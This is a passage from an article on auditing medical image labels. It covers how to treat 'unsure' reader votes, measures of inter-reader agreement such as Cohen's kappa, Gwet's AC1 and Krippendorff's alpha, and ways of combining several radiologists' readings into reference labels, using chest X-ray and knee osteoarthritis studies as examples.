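| No definite majority (last two rows) | 5 | 16 | 13 |

None of the 300 images received three "unsure" votes. Of the 34 without a majority for yes or no, 20 had one vote for each answer, so two readers gave opposite answers and the third was unsure. These 20 look more like disagreements between readers than unreadable images. Some images may still have been inconclusive, since Tang and colleagues say that it was hard to be certain of pneumonia when an X-ray showed several diseases. If readers had been limited to yes or no, all 34 images would have received a majority label, because three votes cannot tie, and the unsure reader would have decided the label for the 20 three-way splits.

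Tang and colleagues did not count the undecided images as errors but kept them in the total, giving an error rate of 20 out of 100 in the random set. This treats every undecided label as correct. The table compares this rate with the results of two other ways of handling them, calculated from the published counts.

| Treatment of undecided images | Random | Lowest values | Highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
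| Kept in the total, not counted as errors | 20/100 = 20% | 65/100 = 65% | 22/100 = 22% |
| Left out altogether | 20/95 = 21% | 65/84 = 77% | 22/87 = 25% |
| All counted as errors | 25/100 = 25% | 81/100 = 81% | 35/100 = 35% |

The top and bottom rows are the lowest and highest rates that these votes allow. The middle row would be right if labels on undecided images were wrong as often as labels on the others, which nobody can check without more evidence.

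The study's main result, that low-valued images had more label errors than random ones, holds however the undecided labels are counted. Even if every undecided label was right in the low-valued set and wrong in the random set, the error rates would be 65% and 25%. The result for high-valued images is less clear. Their error rate was almost the same as that of the random images when undecided labels counted as correct, but the gap grows to ten percentage points when they count as errors. With 100 images in each set, a gap of that size could still be due to chance.

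Undecided images can matter more for one label than for the whole sample. In the random set, the readers rejected four of the five pneumonia labels, and the counts imply that they were undecided about the fifth, so they confirmed none. Among the low-valued images, they rejected all 13 pneumonia labels, so all 16 undecided images were labelled "no pneumonia".

A majority vote can also hide doubt. Of the 52 low-valued images wrongly labelled "no pneumonia", only ten had three votes for pneumonia. The other 42 had two, and the supplement does not show whether the third reader said "no pneumonia" or "unsure". A simplified version of Stutz and colleagues' statistical model gives an idea of how much that third answer matters. In this version, the share of radiologists who would see pneumonia on the image is equally likely, before the vote, to be anything from none to all. After $a$ votes for pneumonia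 and $b$ against, the share follows a beta distribution with parameters $a+1$ and $b+1$. The probability that most radiologists would see pneumonia is 94% after three votes to none and 69% after two votes to one. If the third reader was unsure and the calculation ignores that answer, the probability is 88%.

### The knee radiograph study

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) reported in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* that the treatment of doubtful images can change a study's main finding. They studied whether AI helps untrained people recognise osteoarthritis (joint wear) on knee X-rays.

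Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* gives the grades as 0 (normal), 1 (doubtful), 2 (mild), 3 (moderate) and 4 (severe). At grade 1, the joint space may be slightly narrowed and there may be small bony spurs.

Baltay and colleagues took 50 knee images from the public repository of the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study. The repository's labels put 25 at grade 0 and 25 at grade 2 or higher. The researchers deliberately excluded grade 1. Fifty-one Hungarian school students aged 15 to 18 labelled each knee as diseased or not, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. In the AI session, they recorded an answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The AI was trained on other images with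 the repository's labels, and the researchers chose the 50 so that its answers matched those labels on 35.

One qualified radiologist and two residents (doctors still training in radiology) then graded the same images on the full scale. They did not know the repository's grades, one another's grades, or the answers given by the AI and the students. The researchers mixed in ten more images, chosen to include grade 1 knees, so the readers would not assume every knee was clearly healthy or clearly diseased. If all three readers graded a knee 0, or all three graded it 2 or higher, it was labelled automatically. The readers discussed the rest at a meeting.

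| Repository grade | Panel: 0 | Panel: 1 | Panel: 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (25 images) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| 2 to 4 (25 images) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The panel put 23 of the 50 knees in grade 1, which Baltay and colleagues treat as indeterminate. They analysed the results without these 23 images, then with all of them counted as negative, and then with all of them counted as positive. Counting grade 1 as negative is an established convention. *Knee pain as a predictor of structural progression over 4 years*, which uses data from the same Initiative, classes grades 0 and 1 together as no osteoarthritis on the X-ray.

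For an auditor, the way the 23 images are counted can double the share of labels that appear to be wrong. The panel contradicts 5 of 27 repository labels (19%) if those images are left out, 14 of 50 (28%) if they are counted as negative, and 19 of 50 (38%) if they are counted as positive. These percentages, calculated from the counts above, are not error rates for the repository, because the researchers selected the images to fit the experiment.

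The measured benefit of AI also changed. The odds ratio in the next table is the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect.

| Labels used to score the students | Images | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 |
| Panel, grade 1 left out | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 |
| Panel, grade 1 as negative | 50 | – | – | 1.02 |
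| Panel, grade 1 as positive | 50 | – | – | 1.11 |

In the main analysis, only the first of these effects was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.40, compared with 0.93 to 1.45 for the second). A different test, comparing each student's own scores, did find a small benefit on the 27 images, so the panel's labels do not show that the AI was useless. The accuracies near 80% are also unimpressive, because the panel called 21 of the 27 knees diseased and a student who answered "diseased" every time would have scored 78%.

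The apparent benefit came mostly from the doubtful knees. Judged by the repository's labels, students who had seen the AI's answers corrected 116 wrong answers on the 23 grade 1 images and changed 26 right answers to wrong ones. On the other 27 images, they corrected 68 and changed 33 to wrong ones. The AI had learned the repository's way of labelling, so on knees the panel could not classify, it moved students towards the repository's answer, which the scoring counted as correct.

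Leaving out the doubtful images affected the result more than changing the labels on the rest. Even with the repository's own labels, the odds ratio on the 27 clear images was only 1.14 and not significant. The two analyses that keep all 50 images therefore test relabelling better, and in both, the benefit was smaller than with the repository's labels.

The rule for grade 1 also affected what kind of mistake the students seemed to make. Baltay and colleagues counted over-reliance whenever a student agreed with a wrong AI answer. Every such case was a missed disease when grade 1 was left out or counted as positive, but 247 of the 354 cases were false alarms when it was counted as negative. A researcher who used only one rule could have drawn a misleading conclusion about which AI mistakes students fail to notice.

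The panel's average grade was 1.43, compared with 1.22 in the repository, but Baltay and colleagues caution that their readers may simply grade higher. They do not claim that the panel was right and the repository wrong. The three readers also agreed poorly with one another before the meeting, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on whether an image showed disease. Some images that had received the same set of three grades were given different final grades at the meeting.

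"Indeterminate" is also a questionable name for grade 1, because a reader can be sure that a knee has the faint changes that define the grade. The readers could also have settled on grade 1 at the meeting as a compromise between one who saw a healthy knee and another who saw mild disease. The 23 images may therefore include borderline knees, inconclusive X-rays and disagreements between readers. The supplement lists the three original grades for each image, so other researchers could at least identify the disagreements.

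### The case against an unsure option

Readers may choose "unsure" to avoid effort, a problem survey researchers have debated for decades. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* analysed nine experiments in household surveys to see whether a "no opinion" option spares people from inventing answers or discourages them from working out the opinions they do have. According to the summary in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. That later paper accepts that some people choose "don't know" to avoid effort but questions whether this is the main reason people choose it.

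A radiologist near the end of a batch of 300 images could well be tempted to answer "unsure". But in the household surveys the option appealed most to the least educated respondents, so the result may not apply to specialists. The data Shapley votes show no sign of heavy overuse. In the random set, between 6 and 34 of the 300 answers were "unsure", depending on what the third reader said when the other two agreed. In the low-valued set it was between 22 and 78, so even on these difficult images the readers gave a definite answer at least 74% of the time.

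People also answer "unsure" for reasons other than laziness. *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists several from earlier survey research, including that the scale has no middle category, that the respondent doesn't understand the question, and that the respondent isn't sure what the points on the scale mean. An auditor can deal with these by adding a borderline grade, defining the finding, and asking about image quality separately. The remaining "unsure" answers would then mostly reflect real doubt.

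Research on paid online labellers gives some support for letting readers answer "unsure". *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) argues that the option can improve labels because workers' confidence often tracks their ability, provided that "unsure" answers are also paid, so that workers have less reason to guess. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) agrees that labellers usually judge their own confidence well, but warns that unskilled ones tend to overestimate themselves. An unsure option may therefore lose labels from careful readers while keeping those from overconfident ones.

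The other objection is that researchers who drop every undecided image measure the labels only on easy cases, where the labels are probably better than average. Studies of medical tests have the same problem. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, explain that leaving out patients with intermediate results can make a test look more accurate than it is, because only clearly healthy and clearly ill people remain. They cite a finding that 40% of studies of one type of heart scan excluded missing or inconclusive results.

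An auditor can avoid this objection by offering the option but keeping the images. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends that researchers show indeterminate results separately instead of excluding them, and count them against the test when calculating its accuracy. In an audit, this means adding an "undecided" column to the table that compares dataset labels with reference labels, then counting the undecided labels as errors to get the highest possible error rate. Irvin and colleagues did something similar with the uncertain labels that their software took from reports. They measured accuracy once with every uncertain label resolved correctly and once with every one resolved wrongly.

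Stahlmann and colleagues warn that such worst-case counts are badly biased as estimates, so they are useful only as limits. The limits can also be too wide to help. In the knee study, readers could not decide on 23 of the 50 images, so the error rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of those were errors, to 56%, if all of them were. Users of an audit can judge how far to trust a single figure from the share of images that readers decided, which was 54% in the knee study and 95% in Tang and colleagues' random set.

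An auditor can narrow the range by asking every reader who answers "unsure" which answer seems more likely. This records both the reader's doubt and their best guess, and it takes one extra click on a minority of images. When an image doesn't show enough to settle the question, only other evidence, such as a CT scan or a later X-ray, could replace that guess.

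## Measuring agreement between readers

How closely readers seem to agree depends on how researchers measure agreement. In *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025) had six clinicians label 100 images twice, at least three weeks apart. The clinicians' two sets of answers matched at 0.94 out of 1 by one measure, but only 0.38 by another. Both figures are correct, so an auditor who reports only one can make the same readers look dependable or erratic. Agreement matters because, if three readers often disagree, three others might have produced different reference labels and a different error rate.

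### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of images on which two readers give the same answer:

$$p_o = \frac{a + d}{n}$$

Here $a$ is the number of images both readers call positive, $d$ is the number both call negative, and $n$ is the total. Readers can reach a high value without any skill. Lecture notes from the University of York describe an observer A who answers "yes" in 20 of 100 cases. A agrees with observer B on 80 cases and with observer C on 80, but C answered "no" every time. *Why kappa?* (2022), a blog post by a peer reviewer, calls it "nonsense" to judge agreement good from such rates alone.

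The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would result if each reader gave the same number of positive answers but scattered them over the images at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_A\,p_B + (1 - p_A)(1 - p_B)$$

The shares of images that the two readers call positive are $p_A$ and $p_B$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the readers' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Agreement below chance gives a negative kappa. In the York example, kappa is 0.37 for A and B but 0 for A and C. Cohen's kappa suits two readers who choose between unordered categories, such as "yes" and "no".

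Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), by Landis and Koch. On this scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

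Two datasets with the same percent agreement can have very different kappas. In each of these two invented sets of 100 images, the readers agree on 90.

| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers say yes | 40 | 1 |
| Only reader A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only reader B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both readers say no | 50 | 89 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.5% | 88.7% |
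| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

For the rare finding, each reader says "no" to 94 images, so they would agree on almost 89 if they placed their six positive answers at random. Their actual agreement is higher by little more than one image. Kappa is also unstable here. If the readers had agreed on three positive images instead of one, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.32.

### Is the effect of prevalence a fault?

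Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, shows that kappa can fall sharply even when the readers are as accurate as before. The table below applies his formula to two invented readers who make independent errors and are each right on 95% of images with the finding and 95% of those without it. The last column, which is not part of his argument, gives the chance that reader B also calls an image positive when reader A has.

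| Images with the finding | Percent agreement | Kappa | B confirms A's "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 19% |

An auditor who saw only the kappas might conclude that the readers in the bottom row were poorly trained. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) also call the combination of high agreement and low kappa contradictory. They warn that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms.

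The last column supports the opposing view that kappa measures how well readers can separate positive from negative images in a particular collection, which is harder when positives are rare. When only 1% of images show the finding, most of the readers' positive answers are false alarms, so one reader's "yes" poorly predicts the other's. A low kappa then describes the labels accurately, even if it understates the readers' skill.

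Gwet proposed replacing kappa with AC1, which uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as $p_e = 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of positive answers. He assumes that readers answer most images with certainty and guess on the rest. A guess has a one-in-two chance of matching the other reader's answer. He estimates how often readers guess as $4p(1-p)$, which is highest when the answers divide evenly between "yes" and "no" and close to zero when nearly all are the same. Multiplying this by one half gives $2p(1-p)$. AC1 works for two or more readers, and a related version, AC2, handles ordered grades.

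In an example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people. Both say "yes" to 118, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree 94% of the time, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the negative value counterintuitive. But the raters gave seven "no" answers between them and never gave one to the same person, so anyone who needs to find the negative cases would be right to distrust their ratings.

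The dispute depends on what counts as a guess. If two readers each mark six in every 100 images as positive without looking at them, they will agree on about 89%, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of about 0.87. Gwet's model treats a guess as a coin toss, which he concedes may not always hold. In an audit, a tired reader is more likely to click "no" by default than to toss a coin, so kappa's definition of chance agreement seems safer. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, nevertheless prefer AC1, using three evaluators' ratings of 57 clinical trials as their example.

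Auditors can avoid much of the argument by reporting agreement on positive and negative answers separately, as *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends. Positive agreement is $2a/(2a+b+c)$ and negative agreement is $2d/(2d+b+c)$, where $a$ is the number of images both readers call positive, $d$ is the number both call negative, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one reader calls positive. The next table gives these measures for the two invented sets of 100 images, along with prevalence-adjusted kappa, which fixes chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question.

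| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Positive agreement | 89% | 17% |
| Negative agreement | 91% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the top two rows show that the readers agree about which images lack the rare finding but not about which images have it. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) likewise advises researchers never to report kappa alone.

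### More than two readers, and ordered grades

Most audits use three or more readers. Fleiss provided a version for them in 1971, by extending Scott's pi. For $n$ images with $r$ readings each, let $r_{ik}$ be the number of readers who put image $i$ in category $k$. As Gwet sets out, the formula is again $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, with

$$p_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k \frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

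The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of reader pairs who agree on an image, averaged over all images. With three readers, the share for an image is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if only two agree, and 0 if all three differ. If $p_k$ is the share of all readings in category $k$, the chance that two readings picked independently at random match is $p_e = \sum_k p_k^2$.

Fleiss' kappa is useful when every image has the same number of readings, even if different people read different images, but it can't handle missing readings. Researchers have also often calculated its margin of error wrongly. *Large sample variance of Fleiss' generalized kappa* warns that a widely used formula is invalid for confidence intervals. Geijer and colleagues suggest bootstrapping instead, which means drawing many random samples from the images already read, allowing repeats, and recalculating kappa for each sample.

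Fleiss' and Cohen's kappas ignore the order of grades, so a disagreement between grades 0 and 1 on a knee counts as much as one between 0 and 4. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced partial credit for grades that are close but not identical. On a five-grade scale, linear weights give a one-grade difference 75% of the credit for an exact match, and quadratic weights give it about 94%. The formula also adds partial credit to the agreement expected by chance, so weighting does not automatically raise kappa.

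The choice of weights can still change the result considerably. Suppose two readers sort 100 knees into "healthy", "mild" and "severe". They agree on 20 knees in each grade and differ by one grade on the other 40, with ten in each of the four possible combinations. Kappa is 0.39 without weights, 0.52 with linear weights and 0.67 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the researchers state which weights they used.

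Krippendorff's alpha, which dates from 1970, measures disagreement instead of agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of readers and for categories, ordered grades or measurements. It also tolerates missing readings, so it would suit an audit in which some images have five readings and others only two. One drawback, according to Geijer and colleagues, is that alpha does not separate a systematic difference, such as one reader always grading higher, from random variation.

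### Agreement in the data Shapley study

Tang and colleagues published their three radiologists' votes but no kappa. The votes are enough to calculate the mean pairwise agreement (Fleiss' $p_o$). For the random set, it is (67 × 1 + 29 × 1/3) / 100, or 77%. A match on "unsure" counts as agreement.

| | 100 random | 100 lowest values | 100 highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three readers agree | 67 | 28 | 31 |
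| Two agree | 29 | 62 | 63 |
| All three differ | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean pairwise agreement | 77% | 49% | 52% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.29 to 0.42 | 0.09 to 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.21 |

The kappas are ranges because the published counts do not show what the third reader answered when the other two agreed. The highest possible kappa for the low-valued images is below the lowest possible kappa for the random ones.

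The algorithm found wrong labels, as intended, but it also found images on which experts disagree. The two groups overlap, because most of the mislabelled images showed an opacity, and radiologists can disagree about whether an opacity is pneumonia. By contrast, most images in the random set were probably easy.

Readers disagreed almost as often on the images with the highest Shapley values as on those with low values, although they rejected far fewer labels in the high-valued set. Even the wrongly labelled images in that set showed some abnormality, so it seems more likely that abnormal images are hard to agree on than that a low Shapley value marks an ambiguous image.

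The reference labels are therefore least dependable in the sample where they overturn the most dataset labels. Many of those corrections were decided by two votes out of three, and a different panel might have reversed some of them, so suspect images need more readers than random ones. Agreement measured on a random sample is also a poor guide to how reliable the readings of suspect images are.

### Comparing readers with their own majority

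Some studies compare each reader with the panel's majority vote instead of with the other readers. This inflates agreement, because each reader's own vote helps decide the majority.

Including a reader's own vote in the majority label inflates the kappa between that reader and the majority. Suppose three readers label each image positive or negative by tossing a coin. A reader differs from the majority only when the other two both give the opposite answer, which happens a quarter of the time, so each reader matches the majority on 75% of images. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa between a reader and the majority is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, even though kappa between any two of the readers is 0.

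The kappas in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* are of this kind. Radiologists judged each whole list of labels as "agree all" or not, and the kappa between individual radiologists and the majority was 0.622 (95% confidence interval 0.590 to 0.651). The paper calls this substantial agreement.

Radiologists' kappa with the majority gives a rough estimate of the kappa between pairs of radiologists. When three readers split two to one, one of the three differs from the majority but two of the three pairs disagree, so pairs disagree twice as often as individual readers disagree with the majority. If individual radiologists chose "agree all" about as often as the majority did, in 38% of studies, a kappa of 0.622 with the majority corresponds to about 0.24 between pairs, which is only "fair" on the same scale.

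For individual findings, the paper gives a kappa of 0.484 (0.440 to 0.524) for airspace opacity and 0.809 (0.688 to 0.902) for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Readers who labelled images by tossing a coin would reach about the same value as the one for airspace opacity. The gap between the two values greatly understates how much better the readers agreed on hernia, because comparing readers with their own majority inflates kappa less for rare findings. Readers who marked a random 2% of images would reach a kappa of only about 0.07 with their own majority.

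The radiologists were not necessarily guessing about airspace opacity. Comments were optional, so some studies lack the complete set of three revised lists needed for the conversion to pairs. The suggested labels could have raised agreement, since anyone who chose "agree all" kept the suggested list.

Researchers can avoid the inflation by comparing readers in pairs, or by comparing each reader with a majority formed by other people.

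### Hard images and easy questions

Removing difficult images also raises agreement, without any improvement in the readers. In the knee study, Fleiss' kappa for whether an image showed disease was 0.381 on all 50 images and 0.517 on the 27 left after the researchers excluded doubtful knees. Baltay and colleagues warn against reading the higher figure as the panel's overall reliability, because it leaves out the cases the panel found hardest.

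An unweighted kappa treats all disagreements alike, however far apart the grades are. In one study of knee grading, kappa on the full five-grade scale was only 0.181, but 84% of the grades were within one step of each other. Many of the disagreements were therefore small, although a one-step difference can decide whether a knee counts as diseased.

Agreement is much higher when radiologists only have to decide whether an image is normal. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020), four radiologists with about 30 years' experience each sorted 1,344 images from ChestX-ray14 into normal and abnormal. (The data Shapley study was by a different Tang.) They did not see the reports or one another's answers. On average, pairs of radiologists agreed on 94.8% of images, with a kappa of 0.90.

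The figure is high partly because readers who disagree about whether a shadow is pneumonia or collapsed lung can still agree that the image is abnormal. The researchers had also settled some borderline questions in advance, such as counting an image as normal if it showed only a medical device or a healed rib fracture.

About half the images in the sample were abnormal, which also favoured a high kappa. If the same radiologists read a collection with 5% abnormal images just as accurately, their kappa would be about 0.62 by Gwet's formula. This assumes that they are equally good at recognising normal and abnormal images and that their errors are independent.

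Even the text-mined labels agreed closely with the radiologists on whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, with a kappa of 0.94 against the majority vote of three of them. Software that confuses one disease with another still gets this right as long as both count as abnormal, so the result is not evidence that ChestX-ray14's labels for particular diseases are reliable.

Agreement varies widely on more specific questions. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* measured agreement on X-rays of 218 children in a setting with a high rate of tuberculosis and 674 in one with a low rate. It used the intraclass correlation, another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement.

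| Question | High-rate setting | Low-rate setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alveolar opacity (air sacs filled with fluid or other material) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Uncomplicated pleural effusion | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Consistent with tuberculosis | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Interstitial opacity (in the tissue around the air sacs) | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Cavities in the lung | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The readers agreed more about a visible opacity than about whether the image suggested tuberculosis, a judgement that combines several signs. The two values for cavities show how much agreement on one finding can vary between groups of patients. An average over all findings would hide these differences, so an audit should report agreement for each label.

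### The same reader, twice

Readers also disagree with their own earlier labels. Researchers measure this by asking them to read the same images again after enough time to forget their answers. Pehrson and colleagues did this with two novices, two clinicians of intermediate experience and two with more than ten years' experience. The labels covered findings outside the lungs, such as fractures, enlarged hearts and medical devices.

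| | Same clinician, two rounds | Six clinicians compared |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Positive agreement | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Negative agreement | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The researchers conclude that the annotations are consistent and reliable, particularly for negative findings. But averaged over the labels, only 38% of a clinician's positive answers had a match in the other round. Experience made no obvious difference: positive agreement was 0.36 and 0.33 for the most experienced pair and 0.40 and 0.34 for the novices.

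The kappas are high mainly because most of the findings were rare. The researchers chose the 100 images for their lung findings, so the clinicians answered "no" to nearly every question about anything else. For eight of the labels, positive agreement between clinicians was zero, but the kappas ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. Air under the skin had the highest positive agreement (0.81), but its kappa of 0.91 was lower than any of those eight.

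The same problem occurs with the label "normal". Kappa was similar for the novices (0.78) and the most experienced pair (0.76), but positive agreement was 0.27 for the novices and 0.65 for the experienced pair.

The average of 0.38 may understate agreement on findings that matter. Some of the eight labels with no positive agreement were broad or leftover categories, such as "foreign object" and "other", which a clinician might tick once and pass over the next time for something more specific. Among the six clinicians, positive agreement was 0.50 for an enlarged heart but only 0.26 for fractures.

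Readers who give the same answers every time but disagree with their colleagues are probably using different definitions, and clearer instructions could help. These clinicians, however, were not much more consistent with themselves than with one another. Part of their disagreement must therefore come from oversights or from borderline images that the same person judges differently on different days, and clearer definitions would not remove all of that.

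### Agreement without accuracy

Readers can agree closely and still be wrong. Geijer and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is consistency between readings, from validity, which researchers can establish only with outside evidence. Readers can make the same mistakes if they share the same training or the same mistaken definition, and they can all miss a cancer that is invisible on the X-ray.

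A shared suggestion can also raise agreement without making readers noticeably more accurate, as in the veterinary experiment. The Cambridge radiologists agreed almost perfectly about which reports described consolidation, but this showed only that the reports were easy to interpret.

Disagreement is more informative about error than agreement, because when two readers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them must be wrong. Pairs of the radiologists who sorted images into normal and abnormal disagreed on about 5.2% of images, so the radiologists' average error rate must have been at least 2.6%. It could have been much higher, because an image that both readers misjudged in the same way counts as agreement.

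## Turning several readings into one reference label

Each image needs a single reference label, so an auditor still has disagreements to settle even when readers agree on 95% of images. The auditor can count votes, have the readers or an additional expert settle the disagreements, weight each reader by estimated accuracy, or use evidence from outside the image, such as a CT scan. The best choice depends on why the readers disagree. A vote removes mistakes that only one reader makes, but it is likely to miss a faint fracture that most of them overlook. If none of the readers could see a cancer, combining their readings won't reveal it.

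### Majority vote

Suppose three readers each give the right answer on 80% of images and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the images, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6%.

Real readers tend to make mistakes on the same images. The last column of this table assumes that 10% of the images mislead every reader, and that readers make independent mistakes on the rest. Each reader is still right 80% of the time overall.

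| Number of readers | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |

With shared mistakes, the majority can never be right on more than 90% of the images, however many readers vote.

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, tested majority votes against known diagnoses. Ten chest radiologists read 100 X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer confirmed by pathology and half from people with normal CT scans. The researchers formed every possible panel of three, five, seven and nine from the ten. On average, panels of three detected 65.3% of the cancers and panels of nine detected 68.0%. Ten other radiologists, working alone, detected about two thirds. If nine such readers had missed cancers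 independently, their majority vote would have detected about 85%.

More votes did remove false alarms, raising specificity from 98.4% with three readers to 100% with nine. Different radiologists raised different false alarms, but they mostly missed the same cancers. Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray at all, and structures such as the ribs and heart obscured 23.

### When the panel decides the label

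A majority label can also depend partly on who votes. Eight radiologists read the 500 images in CheXpert's test set. According to the dataset record *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), the official label is the majority vote of five radiologists chosen at random from the eight. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, formed other panels from the same eight and compared the labels each panel would have produced. Agreement was above 90% for pneumothorax and support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but low for pneumonia and consolidation.

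The choice of panel can change the label only when the eight radiologists are split five to three or four to four. This follows from a simple count that is not part of their analysis. There are 56 ways to choose five radiologists from eight. If six of the eight see pneumonia, every panel has a majority for it. If five see it, 10 of the 56 panels vote against it, and if four see it, 28 do. Any two of these panels share at least two members, so panels with no members in common would probably agree less.

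Abdalla and Fine did not examine the images or know how confident the radiologists had been, so they could not tell whether the radiologists disagreed because the images were unclear or because they used different definitions. Disagreement about pneumonia was always likely because it is a clinical diagnosis.

Abdalla and Fine recommend soft labels where appropriate. A soft label records the degree of support for a finding, for example 0.6 if three of five radiologists see it. This preserves the disagreement, which can also affect a model's test score. An auditor who wants to count label errors still has to choose a cutoff, but can report how many of the errors depend on a single vote.

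Researchers sometimes call a majority vote a "consensus" even when the readers never discussed the images. In the 2018 study *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, three chest specialists separately labelled 420 images from ChestX-ray14, and the researchers used the majority vote as "a consensus reference standard". Anyone using "consensus" labels should check whether the readers settled their disagreements by discussion or by majority vote.

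### Google's anonymous discussions

In 2019, Google Research released new labels for 4,374 ChestX-ray14 images, 2,412 for developing models and 1,962 for testing them. Three radiologists reviewed each image and settled their disagreements in an anonymous online discussion, so that a colleague's seniority or personality would not influence them. A patent on a system of this kind, *Deep Learning System for Diagnosis of Chest Conditions from Chest Radiograph*, describes rounds in which readers share written comments and marks on the image. The final label is the consensus or the majority finding.

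According to Google Research, discussion often helped the panels identify difficult findings that only one radiologist had noticed at first. Four other radiologists, each reading the test images alone, detected about 79% of the pneumothoraces that the panels had identified in the ChestX-ray14 images, but only 52% of those in images from the Apollo Hospitals network. The comparison treats the panels' labels as correct, so some of the cases counted as missed may have been the panels' mistakes.

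When creating the new labels, the researchers left out images with technical problems, such as poor quality, and those with incomplete first readings, according to RSNA, which published the study. An audit that used only these labels would provide little information about ChestX-ray14's worst images.

### Comparing votes with discussion

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested whether discussion makes labels more reproducible. The Google-led team used 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals, selected so that six findings appeared more often than usual. Nine American-certified radiologists worked in two separate groups, and three from each group read each image.

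The radiologists first labelled the images independently. If a panel disagreed, its members took turns, in random order, relabelling the image and leaving comments the others could read. Both panels had up to two rounds, and one continued for up to three more. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. Most disagreements (88%) ended within two rounds.

The researchers had no CT scans to show which panel was right, so they used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the two panels agreed. In the "any reader" column, a finding counts as present if at least one of the three radiologists reported it.

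| Finding | One reader from each group | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Oedema, at least moderate | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority voting beat single readers on every finding. Discussion improved on the majority vote mainly for fractures and oedema, and made little difference for the other findings.

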